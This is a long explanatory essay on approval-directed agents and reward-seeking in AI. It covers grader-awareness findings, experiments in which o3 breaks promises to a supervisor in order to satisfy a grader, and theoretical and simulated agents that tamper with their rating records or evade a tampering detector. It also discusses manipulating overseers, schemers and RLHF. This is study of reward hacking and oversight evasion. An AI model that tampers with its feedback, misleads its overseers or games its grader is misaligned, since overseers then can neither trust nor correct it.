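According to a summary by Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. Anthropic also found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This effect does not show whether the model values the grader's verdict.

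### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's behaviour under a single reward is weak evidence about its aims. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), models were rewarded with the grades they gave their own answers, and they inflated those grades. A top grade always earned more than an honest lower one, so training favoured inflation whether or not the models aimed at reward.

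Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed what models believed about their graders. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. They trained two copies of o3 on thousands of artificial articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents claimed that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's claimed the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI systems respond to them, so the copies had no example to imitate.

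Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

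The late checkpoint usually followed the grader over the company's leadership, regardless of which one wanted honesty. A test about falsifying reports showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested neutral preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the checkpoints sided with the grader more as training went on, though the trend was weaker or uncertain in some tests. Preferences between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed less.

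To check their method, the team trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. In short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model favoured. In three other sets of tests, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The team also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. In a test of how models wrote loops, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

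This is much better evidence of reward-seeking than written reasoning alone, because the researchers changed a belief and the model's behaviour changed with it. As Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, it still does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another aim. A commenter on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* interprets the method as showing which authority a model follows because of its training or predisposition, which is a weaker claim than that the model plans ahead to please that authority. The researchers suspect that outcome rewards are the main cause, so the results may not apply to agents trained one step at a time on approval.

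### What kind of aim it might be

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* includes the view of a more sceptical critic, who thinks Claude Opus acts less like a system pursuing a goal, even the goal of convincing a foolish judge that the user is satisfied, than like one obeying an "overpowering urge". A reply cites the experiments with changed beliefs as evidence that models adapt to what they think graders want. Those experiments are evidence against a fixed habit in o3, but a flexible habit of doing whatever graders reward could produce the same results without much planning.

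If models pursue success in training, they may not be aiming for exactly reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a wider family of possible aims, including high reward over a whole training episode, reinforcement of each individual action, and deployment. Training on approval one step at a time would seem to favour an agent that wants each action reinforced. Such an agent would still have a reason to mislead the overseer about its present action.

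Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' misalignment as "somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. It describes fitness-seekers as notably safer in many ways than schemers, which earn approval in order to gain power later. One reason, given by a contributor to the discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, is that a fitness-seeker will probably behave in deployment much as it did in training, and its unwanted aims are likely to be more limited in time and in what they require. A schemer with misaligned aims may behave just as well in training and then try to take over.

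## How an agent could corrupt the approval it is judged by

Whether or not it wants high ratings for their own sake, the traveller's booking agent could corrupt her approval in three ways:

- It could tamper with the record, by opening the file that holds her ratings and changing the numbers.
- It could mislead her about a single action, by describing a dull hotel so well that she rates the booking highly.
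- It could change her over time, through suggestions that each win her honest approval but together make her an easier judge.

A defence against one of these may do nothing about the others.

### Tampering with the record

Christiano claimed that even an Arthur who learns from examples would not try to manipulate the record of his ratings. A reader doubted this and compared Arthur to a version of AIXI (a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward) that looks only one step ahead. The reader thought that Arthur, like this agent, would take over the terminal where Hugh enters ratings if he could do so in a single step.

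Christiano answered that an action determines which rating the agent gets and may also change the ratings themselves. The one-step reward maximizer takes both effects into account, but Arthur considers only which action has the higher rating. In Christiano's example, action X would make Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 above X. The table adds starting ratings for illustration.

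| | Hugh's rating of X | Hugh's rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| If Arthur takes X | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| If Arthur takes Y | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The reward maximizer compares the 0.7 it would get for taking X with the 0.6 it would get for taking Y, so it takes X. Arthur compares the two ratings within a row. If he assigns probability p to taking X, the expected ratings are 0.5 + 0.2p for X and 0.6 + 0.2p for Y. Y's expected rating is 0.1 higher for any p, so Arthur takes Y.

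This works only if Arthur compares the ratings of alternative actions under the same assumption about which action he takes. Hugh therefore has to rate some actions that Arthur does not take. If Hugh rated only the actions Arthur took, X would get 0.7 and Y would get 0.6, and Arthur would learn to prefer X.

### A takeover that fulfils its own prediction

Action X raises every rating by the same amount, but manipulation can be more selective. The reader imagined an argument that would give Hugh alien values and make him think highly of Arthur for showing him the argument. Christiano simplified this to a choice between hacking Hugh and doing nothing. The ratings might be as follows, using illustrative numbers.

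| | Rating for doing nothing | Rating for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is now | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hugh after the hack | 0 | 1 |

The reward maximizer compares 0.8 with 1 and hacks. Arthur's choice depends on what he expects himself to do. If he thinks he will hack with probability p, the expected rating is 0.8 × (1 − p) for doing nothing and p for hacking. Hacking has the higher expected rating when p is above 4/9, or about 44%. So if Arthur is confident either way, he has good reason to do what he already expects to do. Christiano thought it was hard to know whether Arthur would hack, and that it would depend on lower-level parts of the agent.

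He conceded that Arthur could seize the rating channel for the same reason. If Arthur expects to control the record, he can expect a high rating for seizing it, which makes seizing it the action with the highest predicted rating. This prediction can be self-fulfilling even though nothing in the design makes Arthur want control. The problem is worse if whoever controls the record can also rate past actions, because an outsider who displaced Hugh could then retroactively approve everything Arthur did to help. Christiano considered outsiders the main remaining vulnerability.

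He relied less on Arthur's way of comparing ratings than on two other defences. One was to make each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. The other was to define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen.

The reader replied that the length of a step depends on the model Arthur learns. An action might immediately cut off Hugh's terminal, then take as long as necessary to gain access to it. If no rating arrives in between, Arthur may treat all of this as one step. Small actions also protect Hugh only if nobody can revise old ratings. Otherwise, a ten-step takeover could earn a high rating for every step at the end. The risk also returns if Arthur proposes whole plans for Hugh to evaluate, though Christiano thought it would then be easier to manage because people could watch the plan unfold.

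### Asking about a different action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) bases a training algorithm on the idea of rating actions that the agent does not take. It starts from a safe but impractical procedure in which the agent describes an action and takes it only after a supervisor has scored it. The action therefore can't tamper with its own score, but the agent has to wait for the supervisor at every step.

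Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. Each round works as follows:

1. The agent observes the current state, s, and samples an action, a, from its policy.
2. It independently samples a second action, k, from the same policy. This is the query.
3. It carries out a.
4. The overseer rates k as an action to take in state s. If a tampered with the record, the agent receives a corrupted version of this rating.
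5. The training algorithm uses the rating to adjust how likely the agent is to choose k. It learns nothing about a from this round.

Suppose the booking agent has two actions and chooses each half the time. It can book a good flight, which the traveller rates 1, or edit her ratings file, which she rates 0. Editing the file adds 10 to the next rating, whichever action that rating is for.

| Action the agent carries out | Action she rates | Recorded rating |
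|---|---|---|
| Books the flight | Booking the flight | 1 |
| Books the flight | Editing the file | 0 |
| Edits the file | Booking the flight | 11 |
| Edits the file | Editing the file | 10 |

The average recorded rating is 6 for booking the flight and 5 for editing the file. The difference is 1, the same as in her true ratings, so the agent learns to book the flight. Ordinary training uses only the rounds in which both actions are the same. In those rounds, booking gets 1 and editing gets 10, so the agent learns to edit the file.

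The general proof concerns policy-gradient training, which changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k|s)

Here δ(s, k) is the overseer's true approval of k, and c is the amount that tampering adds to it. π(k|s) is the probability that the policy chooses k in state s, and ∇log π(k|s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make k more likely. The average update is

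E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k|s)]

The second term is a product of two averages because c depends on a, and the agent sampled a and k independently. The average of ∇log π(k|s) over all possible queries equals the gradient of the sum of their probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero and the term disappears, leaving only the true approval. If k were the same action as a, the agent could make c larger by choosing a tampering action, and the term would not disappear.

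The cancellation holds only on average. A large c can still distort a single update, so tampering may make learning noisier without biasing it.

Uesato and colleagues also applied the idea to Q-learning, in which the agent learns a value for each action. This version has to correct for the agent asking about some actions more often than others. Without the correction, the agent can end up tampering even though it receives the same feedback.

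### Apples and movable blocks

The researchers tested both versions in REALab, a 3D simulation in which the agent can physically interfere with its feedback. The simulation stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode.

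The approval came from a network that the researchers had trained on secure rewards. It rated actions by how much they helped with the task and was not meant to penalize tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and recorded feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
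| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards that the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with approval that the agent maximizes one step at a time. Agents trained this way without decoupling did not look for the blocks, but threw one if they came across it while collecting apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, it lowered the rate to that of the agent with secure rewards, which gained nothing by moving the blocks.

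The detector caught every episode in which a separate agent tampered. But the agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting the detector off. Uesato and colleagues suggest that developers could use a detector to decide whether to deploy a system instead of training the system against it.

These results support the theory, but they come from a simple task with accurate, simulated approval. Each result is the average of only two runs, and most of the agents trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Decoupling may also make a human overseer's job harder, because she has to judge what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action.

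### Where the cancellation fails

The proof assumes that tampering changes all ratings equally. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real situations, because some actions raise the rating only for queries about themselves. They call these actions self-aggrandizing.

Suppose that editing the traveller's file changes her recorded rating for that action to 10 and leaves her other ratings unchanged. If the agent edits the file with probability p, the average recorded rating for editing is 10p, while booking the flight still gets 1. Training then favours editing once p is above 10%, which is the training version of Arthur's self-fulfilling hack. Uesato and colleagues suspect, but did not prove, that decoupled approval could still work if the agent rarely chooses such actions, so the starting policy would matter a great deal.

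They also thought real agents would probably choose high-level actions, such as instructions to another system, because people can rate these more easily. That makes decoupling more useful, since a single instruction could set off a long series of movements that ends in tampering. Using high-level actions also conflicts with Christiano's advice to keep actions small.

### Work since 2020

Later work has taken up the aim of decoupled approval more than its algorithm. In their paper on MONA, Farquhar and colleagues describe decoupled approval as similar to their own approach but with stronger assumptions and more conceptual implementations. Unlike decoupled approval, MONA does not require the overseer to rate an action the agent did not take. Hacking returned in the trial-run version of their loan experiment, which shows that separating the agent from the source of its approval is not enough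 if the approval still depends on what the agent's action causes. This does not refute the 2020 algorithm, in which the overseer gives her own opinion of the query.

Language models that grade their own answers make another kind of corruption possible. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) studies models that use the same parameters to write answers and to reward them. A bad update to how the model answers can also damage its grading, even if the model takes no action to tamper with it, and the errors can grow over successive rounds. The paper proposes changing each update so that it interferes less with the grading. It calls this decoupling too, but the method separates two effects of training and doesn't involve asking about a different action.

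No one seems to have published a test of the 2020 algorithm on a large language model, so it is unclear how well it would work when the ratings come from people the agent can write to.

### Making one action look good

Arthur's way of comparing ratings and decoupled approval both protect the rating from the effects of carrying out an action. But the overseer has to look at an action to rate it, and a misleading description can sway her rating even if the agent never carries out the action. If the traveller would rate the dull hotel 0.9 after reading the agent's account of it, the algorithm treats 0.9 as her true approval, and decoupling preserves that rating. MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead her in this way.

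The hypothetical Hugh could be corrupted too. One critic of Christiano's essay expected that an agent describing every possible plan to a simulated Hugh would find one that brainwashes him. Someone pointed out in reply that the harm would come from describing the plan rather than carrying it out. The agent would still be acting on a brainwashed Hugh's opinion.

One possible remedy is to show overseers the simulated outcome of an AI's action, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a way to reduce flattery. This could reveal that the hotel is dull, but it also brings back the risk of multi-step hacks, so Farquhar and colleagues prefer other ways of making the overseer harder to fool.

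### Telling the overseer what the agent knows

Christiano used the term "informed oversight" for the problem of making the overseer harder to fool. In his account, the overseer must be able to work out everything the agent knows about how good its proposed action is. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem more formally. Agent A produces an action y, whose true value is U(y), and a more intelligent agent B gives it a reward, B(y). If A can't predict any difference between B(y) and U(y), A does best by trying to maximize U(y). If A knows something about y that B doesn't, it may be able to exploit B's error.

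B may be unable to judge y even if it is smarter than A, because A may have chosen y using thoughts that B never has. Suppose a Sudoku puzzle has many solutions, and A finds one and hands in part of it. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions won't match the numbers A handed in, so B can't tell whether those numbers belong to a full solution. Or suppose B wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. If B can't detect the messages, it has to give every picture the same score, and A gains nothing by leaving them out.

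A comment on the page points out that A can prove its Sudoku answer is good by showing the rest of the solution, but there is no short proof that a picture contains no hidden message. There is a short proof only when the picture does contain one. The overseer therefore needs a way to get the agent to reveal arguments against its own action.

B could read A's thoughts only if it understood how A's mind works. Christiano thought the overseer needs to know only which facts the agent knows, which is less than understanding everything it does. But the overseer may need more than a copy of the agent's observations. The booking agent may have learned from millions of past trips that a certain evening flight is often cancelled in November, which the traveller can't see by looking at the same timetable. Christiano thought access to the training data might help, but an overseer may not be able to use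 it as well as the agent did.

He also suggested rewarding the agent for explaining itself. The agent would choose an action and an explanation together, and its score would be the overseer's rating plus a bonus for how informative the explanation is. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this causes trouble when a good explanation lowers the rating. Suppose the traveller rates the hotel 8 if she doesn't know about the building site next door and 3 if she does. With a bonus of 4 for telling her, the agent scores 7 if it tells her and 8 if it doesn't. A bonus of 6 would make it tell her, but a large bonus also gives it a reason to choose actions that need a lot of explaining.

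An agent's explanations can also mislead the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues allow a MONA agent to argue for its action before the overseer rates it, but note that this can make single-step hacking more likely. Informed oversight would solve most of the problem of misleading actions if it worked, but none of these proposals ensures that the overseer learns what the agent has an incentive to leave out.

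### Changing the overseer by approved steps

Suppose that each month the traveller is comfortable letting her agent take over ten more decisions. After ten months, it makes a hundred decisions that she used to make herself. She would have refused this at the start, but she approved each step by the standards she had at the time, and each step changed what seemed normal to her.

An agent may also have a reason to bring about such changes. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant that regularly asks its user to rate her satisfaction and learns to raise the ratings. Over time, it may lead her to rate more generously, or give her simpler preferences that are easier to satisfy.

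Koen Holtman, who has worked on agents that let people press a stop button, had a similar worry about act-based agents. He feared that a well-meaning one would conclude that people are much easier to model accurately once they are all addicted to some extreme drug. This concerned him more than the possibility that it would fail to learn what people want.

Christiano's design is meant to prevent this by requiring each step to win approval itself. Arthur gets no credit for predicting Hugh more accurately next year, and Hugh would give drugging everyone a very low rating. In a related answer to Holtman, Hubinger said he wanted agents that care only about their reward within the current episode, but that producing them reliably was still a very open problem.

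Holtman agreed that short-sightedness could be useful for now, but thought an agent that ignores long-term effects would be unsafe in many situations and might build a successor that was not short-sighted. He preferred to make agents indifferent to whether people press the button, so that people could correct bad influence when they noticed it. Hubinger replied that an agent could be indifferent to the button and still influence people in other ways.

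Requiring approval for each step works well in the drug example, because Hugh would object to the first step. It works much less well for the traveller's hundred decisions, because she really does approve of each one. One-step training removes the agent's incentive to plan this drift, but the drift can still happen unplanned.

Wei Dai argued that if persuasion corrupts a user's values, an agent that defers to her may be unable to repair the damage, because it follows her actual judgement and would adopt the corrupted values too. An AI that understood how to settle philosophical questions, or that followed an idealized version of the user, might be able to undo the corruption later. He thought that any corruption before people switched to one of these other designs would probably be permanent.

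Shah asked why the overseer and a corrigible AI could not work on those philosophical questions together. Wei Dai replied that scientists can check a theory against experiments, but philosophers have no comparable test, so people might be unable to tell whether an AI was improving their values or corrupting them. Shah granted that the argument was strong but remained optimistic, partly because philosophical progress seems to have made the world better over the past few centuries. He admitted that this was weak evidence, since people would think the world had improved even if their ancestors' values had been corrupted.

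The traveller could guard against drift by asking whether she would have approved a year ago. This test would catch the hundred decisions, but it would also count against anything she had sensibly changed her mind about. Christiano wants the overseer to become wiser, so the agent can't simply preserve her old opinions. It needs a way to distinguish learning from corruption, which is part of the unsolved problem of defining good reflection.

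Christiano's proposal also lets Hugh, the overseer, approve his own replacement. A commenter pointed out that a manipulator would then have to persuade Hugh only once, instead of influencing every later decision. The commenter suggested also requiring an outside observer's approval, though a manipulator might persuade the observer too.

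## Putting a model of the overseer inside the agent's planning

An agent that wants the traveller to be pleased with her trip could succeed by changing her idea of a good trip. Changing her idea doesn't help if the agent judges each plan by what she thinks of it before the plan has affected her. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), alignment researcher Abram Demski described approval-direction as this kind of solution and compared it to an older way of stopping agents from tampering with their own goals.

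### Tampering with the goal and tampering with the person

Researchers call it wireheading when an agent takes control of the signal that is supposed to measure its success. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes set out Demski's comparison in four steps. For the booking agent, they would go like this:

1. The agent chooses the plan that will make its utility function output the highest number. It edits the function to output a million, whether or not the traveller reaches Lisbon.
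2. The agent scores plans with the utility function it has now. Editing the function does not get her to Lisbon, so the agent rejects that plan.
3. The agent chooses the plan that will get the highest rating from the traveller afterwards. It deceives her or changes what she wants.
4. The agent scores plans by what the traveller thinks of them now. She does not want to be deceived, so the agent rejects that plan too.

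Demski called the tampering in step 1 the easy problem of wireheading and the manipulation in step 3 the hard problem. The solution to the easy problem is older than approval-direction. According to Byrnes, Demski attributed it to Daniel Dewey (2011), who attributed it to Nick Hay (2005). Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna analysed it in detail in 2019 under the name "current-RF (reward function) optimization". Current-RF optimization doesn't solve the hard problem, because if the agent's current reward function measures how much the traveller likes her trip, the agent can manipulate her without changing the function.

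Step 4 depends on when she judges the plan. A brainwashed person is happy in hindsight about having been brainwashed, as Byrnes noted in a later essay, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, so the agent has to use the verdict she would give before the plan is carried out. Even then, this protects her only from plans she would object to. The agent may still find a plan that she mistakenly rates highly, as Turner argued about imagined judges.

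### A stand-in for the overseer

The real traveller can't take part in step 4 because the agent considers far too many plans for her to rate, and it may represent them in a way that no person can read. The agent therefore needs a learned overseer to predict her verdicts. These predictions may differ from the verdicts she would actually give, and relying on them may limit what the agent can do.

Demski gave an example of how a learned concept can diverge from the intended one. Designers who want to teach a system to build bridges might label some situations as bridge-building and others as not. The system might then conclude that "building a bridge" means "being one of the situations that people labelled as bridge-building". This fits the labels at least as well as the intended meaning. More labels can't rule it out, because that would require people to label the same situation both ways.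 A learned overseer could similarly take approval to mean whatever rating is in the record, as Arthur might when he learns from examples.

Demski suggested asking people about made-up cases where the two meanings give different answers, such as bridges in an imaginary world where nobody labels anything. He also wanted people to evaluate the system's hypotheses, but they would need explanations of its model of the world that they could understand, and he considered providing these a large problem in itself.

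Designers also have to decide how long the learned overseer should keep learning. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes described a dilemma. If the learned overseer keeps learning from new ratings, the agent will eventually reach situations, perhaps involving new technology, where the ratings no longer match what the designers intended. If it stops learning, its old judgements lose their meaning as the world and the agent's understanding of it change. For example, the learned overseer may have learned that the traveller dislikes giving out her home address, but not whether she would object to some future form of digital identity.

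Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable. He leans towards continued learning, mainly because that is how human values already work. He used to connect stopping the updates with getting a less ruthless agent, but now thinks that stopping them produces things like phobias and risk aversion, and that kindness has to come from rewarding the right thing.

Demski raised the other difficulty, which is how an approval-directed agent could be capable enough to compete with systems that plan ahead. Byrnes illustrates it with a nanotechnology plan that the overseer doesn't understand. In step 3, the overseer is outside the agent and can wait to see what the agent produces. In step 4, a model of her has to evaluate ideas while the agent is still thinking, so it can reject a good idea she doesn't understand before the agent has developed it. Christiano's answer was amplification, which Byrnes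 rejects.

### Fooling someone you admire

Byrnes thinks people sometimes solve the hard problem of wireheading through pride. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and could probably get it later by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers doing this, he imagines that Hugh would be appalled by the plan itself. The plan then seems bad to Alex, so he drops it.

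In this example, the imagined Hugh does the job of the learned overseer in step 4. He is part of how Alex evaluates plans, so Alex has a reason not to manipulate the real Hugh even when sure it would work. Byrnes acknowledged that Alex might manipulate Hugh anyway if other desires outweighed this reason. Alex also acts on what he believes Hugh values, and that belief could be wrong.

The example may help with the difficulty about capability. A commenter asked whether human thinkers face the same constraint, since very able people may also work on problems where others can't judge their ideas. Byrnes replied that he had a narrower kind of influence in mind. A physicist might let the imagined approval of Jesus or a cartoon character guide her conduct, but not her work on string theory, which neither could evaluate.

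A learned overseer might likewise object to lying even if it didn't understand nanotechnology. It could then allow many ideas that the real overseer would not follow. But it would be much less useful against an honest plan whose dangers only a nanotechnology expert could see.

### Approval Reward

Byrnes attributes Alex's pride to what he calls Approval Reward. In his account, the human brain's innate reward function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. Approval Reward is the part of that function that makes it pleasant when someone we like or admire thinks well of us. According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), it is strongest when two people pay attention to each other, but it also operates when one of them only imagines what the other would think. Byrnes suspects that this happens thousands of times a day.

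An ordinary reward for good behaviour would not have the same effect. Suppose a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices a robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be seen following the rules, which it could achieve by deception. In humans, Approval Reward responds to a person's own thoughts and plans, so a plan to deceive can feel bad even if nobody would find out.

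It also rewards people immediately for steps in a long plan. Byrnes thinks that someone saving for three months to buy a car usually feels proud each time she puts money aside, and that this pride keeps her going, even though she seems to be accepting something unpleasant now for a benefit later. MONA similarly motivates an agent by rewarding each step immediately for its expected usefulness.

If Byrnes is right, Approval Reward could also make an agent more willing to accept correction. A goal-directed agent tends to protect its goal, but which desires people want to have depends largely on what their friends and idols would admire. If they admire people who change their minds, a person has less reason to protect her present goals.

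The evidence for Approval Reward is indirect. Byrnes started from general principles of neuroscience and learning algorithms, and proposed a circuit involving a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. He argued that this circuit would explain many familiar features of social life. The cell groups are hypothetical, and he says the details of the mechanism are not settled. Everyday experience supports the claim that some people refuse to deceive those they admire, but it is much weaker evidence that this circuit is the reason.

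An AI system might not have anything similar. Byrnes expects agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning to lack Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately include it, which nobody yet knows how to do. Even then, the same reward might affect an AI differently because it would not have a human body or childhood.

Byrnes offers no plan for aligning AI, as he said in the March essay and again in the discussion below it. He studies people like Alex to find out what a mind can do. He compared this to the Wright brothers, who learned from soaring birds but built an aeroplane that did not look like a bird.

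### Who corrects the imagined judge

One commenter on the March essay pointed out that imagined approval has no feedback to correct it. If Alex's idea of Hugh drifts from what is good, imagining Hugh's approval will not reveal the error. The commenter also thought that people working on philosophy and long-term strategy mainly want approval from real people.

Byrnes answered that what people mainly do matters little for his purpose. If a few people sometimes act from pride in their own virtue, brains are capable of it, and he can try to learn how. He believes some people do this even when they are sure nobody will find out, or when the people they care about most will despise them for it. This answers doubts about whether such motives exist but doesn't provide a way to correct them.

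Byrnes's July notes return to this problem in a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, both representing his own views. The pessimist observes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent AI could find lies with no realistic chance of discovery, so imagining being caught would not restrain it. People also tend to go wrong without social contact, or when they have unchecked power over others, which suggests that imagined approval needs occasional correction from real people.

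The optimist replies that Byrnes worries about being caught even in lies that the other person would not mind, yet readily annoys people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident he is right. He seems to care more about being honest than about being liked. Byrnes concluded that such motives can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the mind develops them in the right way.

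Another objection concerns whose approval an AI would come to value. A commenter on the March essay pointed out that people seek approval from whole groups they identify with, and imagined an AI that identifies with a group of other AIs. Its values might then drift with the group's. Byrnes's July notes suggest a partial remedy, in which programmers choose which people the AI admires by using software that recognises them on video and triggers the reward only for them. He acknowledges that an AI might later modify itself and undo such choices, though he expects any plan of his that works at all to be stable in this respect.

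A commenter in the March discussion also suggested that well-meaning people may do good partly because their intelligence is limited. The commenter argued that developers couldn't rely on the same limit in AI because somebody would copy the design and remove it. Byrnes had argued that at least some people make the world better and that an AI could resemble them, but that doesn't show that their motives would have the same effects in a far more capable mind.

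### Doubts about the route through admiration

Byrnes returned to these ideas in May and July 2026 and became more doubtful about some of them. In his May essay, he looked for a precise distinction between manipulating people and giving them good advice. He reviewed several proposals and found none he could use. One was to make the AI indifferent to what people end up wanting. But Byrnes wants an AI that can explain unfamiliar ideas, and he thinks it can't do this well unless it cares whether people understand, and their understanding affects what they want. He now guesses that corrigibility has no precise definition that would be useful in practice.

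An AI could instead learn which kinds of influence people consider good or bad, an approach Byrnes connects with approval-directed agents. He worries that people's judgements can change. His hypothetical AI would also want people to feel pleasure, and might gradually shift social norms until people approved of a future devoted only to pleasure. If the learned model of the overseer were updated to match their opinions, it would approve too. The AI might even think of this as helpful advice, just as people prefer to say that they inspire others rather than manipulate them.

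In July, Byrnes withdrew part of this objection. He now thinks he was wrong to treat the problem as impossible to solve in principle, because an AI with enough foresight could notice that it was slowly changing people's values and disapprove of doing so. However, the AI's different motives could still be badly balanced.

But the same notes raise a more direct doubt about the example of Alex and Hugh. Developers could choose Hugh as the person whose approval an AI wants, but they would have little control over how it learns to get that approval. Hugh will praise some honest actions, but he may also praise dishonest ones. Byrnes thinks the AI would therefore tend to learn to seem honest, which is easier than learning to be honest.

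He finds it more promising to start from something the AI enjoys for its own sake. If it disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things, it might come to admire others who shared this trait and take pride in being clear and truthful itself. Real people's approval would still matter, partly because the AI would need to want to share its insights with them.

Byrnes also concluded that aiming for corrigibility in Christiano's sense would be harder and worse than building an AI that seeks the truth and is willing to disagree with people. In his dialogue, the pessimist argues that an AI motivated by immediate approval would flatter people, and one motivated by eventual approval would brainwash them. Even an AI that took pride in being helpful might flatter them, since few people consider it helpful to keep arguing with someone who wants to stop. Byrnes prefers the truth-seeking AI to the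 alternatives he considered, but wrote of that plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail".

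## Language-model assistants as approximate approval-directed agents

Developers have trained chatbots on people's approval for several years, so today's assistants provide some evidence about Christiano's design. Preference training, a standard method, rewards a language model for responses that people would rate highly. In its simplest form, it comes close to training an approval-directed agent, though none of today's assistants follows Arthur's procedure exactly.

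### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. This stage is pretraining. Developers then usually train the model to imitate good responses to sample requests, which they call supervised fine-tuning. Preference training comes next. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

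1. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices. This is usually another neural network, which takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a score, r(x, y).
3. They use reinforcement learning to make the language model write responses with high scores, but penalize it for moving too far from its starting point.

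AI systems can make some of the choices too. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) explain that the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 learned about helpfulness from people and about harmlessness from an AI.

To fit the reward model, developers typically use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

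P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

If two responses have the same score, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. If one scores 2 and the other 1, the one that scores 2 has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

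The language model then learns to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started as, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart their responses are. The number β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy under this objective gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the traveller asks about a hotel. The starting model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and an enthusiastic one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 1 and 2. The best policy gives the enthusiastic answer 23% of the time if β is 1, 45% if β is 0.5, and 94% if β is 0.2.

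The size of β therefore determines which kind of act-based agent the model resembles. With a very large β, it keeps imitating the examples it learned from, while with a β close to 0, it almost always gives the response with the highest score, as an approval-directed agent would. The penalty also makes it harder for the model to find rare responses that the reward model scores far too highly.

Some newer methods change the details. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

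### The response as the action

In the simplest case, an episode consists of one prompt, one response and one score. The response is the action, and the reward model is a learned overseer that predicts how a rater would judge it. The user's later behavior doesn't affect the score, so, as with MONA, the model gets no extra reward for making the user easier to please later.

A single step, however, is one full response, which may contain thousands of tokens. Training applies the final score to all of them, so even a trick that spans the whole response is a single-step hack.

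The table compares this simple case with the procedure in *Approval directed agents*.

| | Christiano's design | Preference-trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **What the overseer rates** | One action | One response |
| **Effect of later events** | They count only if the overseer foresees them | They count only if the rater foresees them |
| **Who judges** | One overseer, Hugh | Many raters, users or AI judges |
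| **How they judge** | Hypothetically, after hours of thought and with help | Actually, and often within minutes |
| **Who predicts the rating** | The agent, each time it acts | A reward model, during training |
| **How the agent chooses** | It takes the action with the highest expected rating | It samples from habits that training has shaped |
| **Why it acts** | Because it expects approval | Possibly for other reasons, including a trained character |

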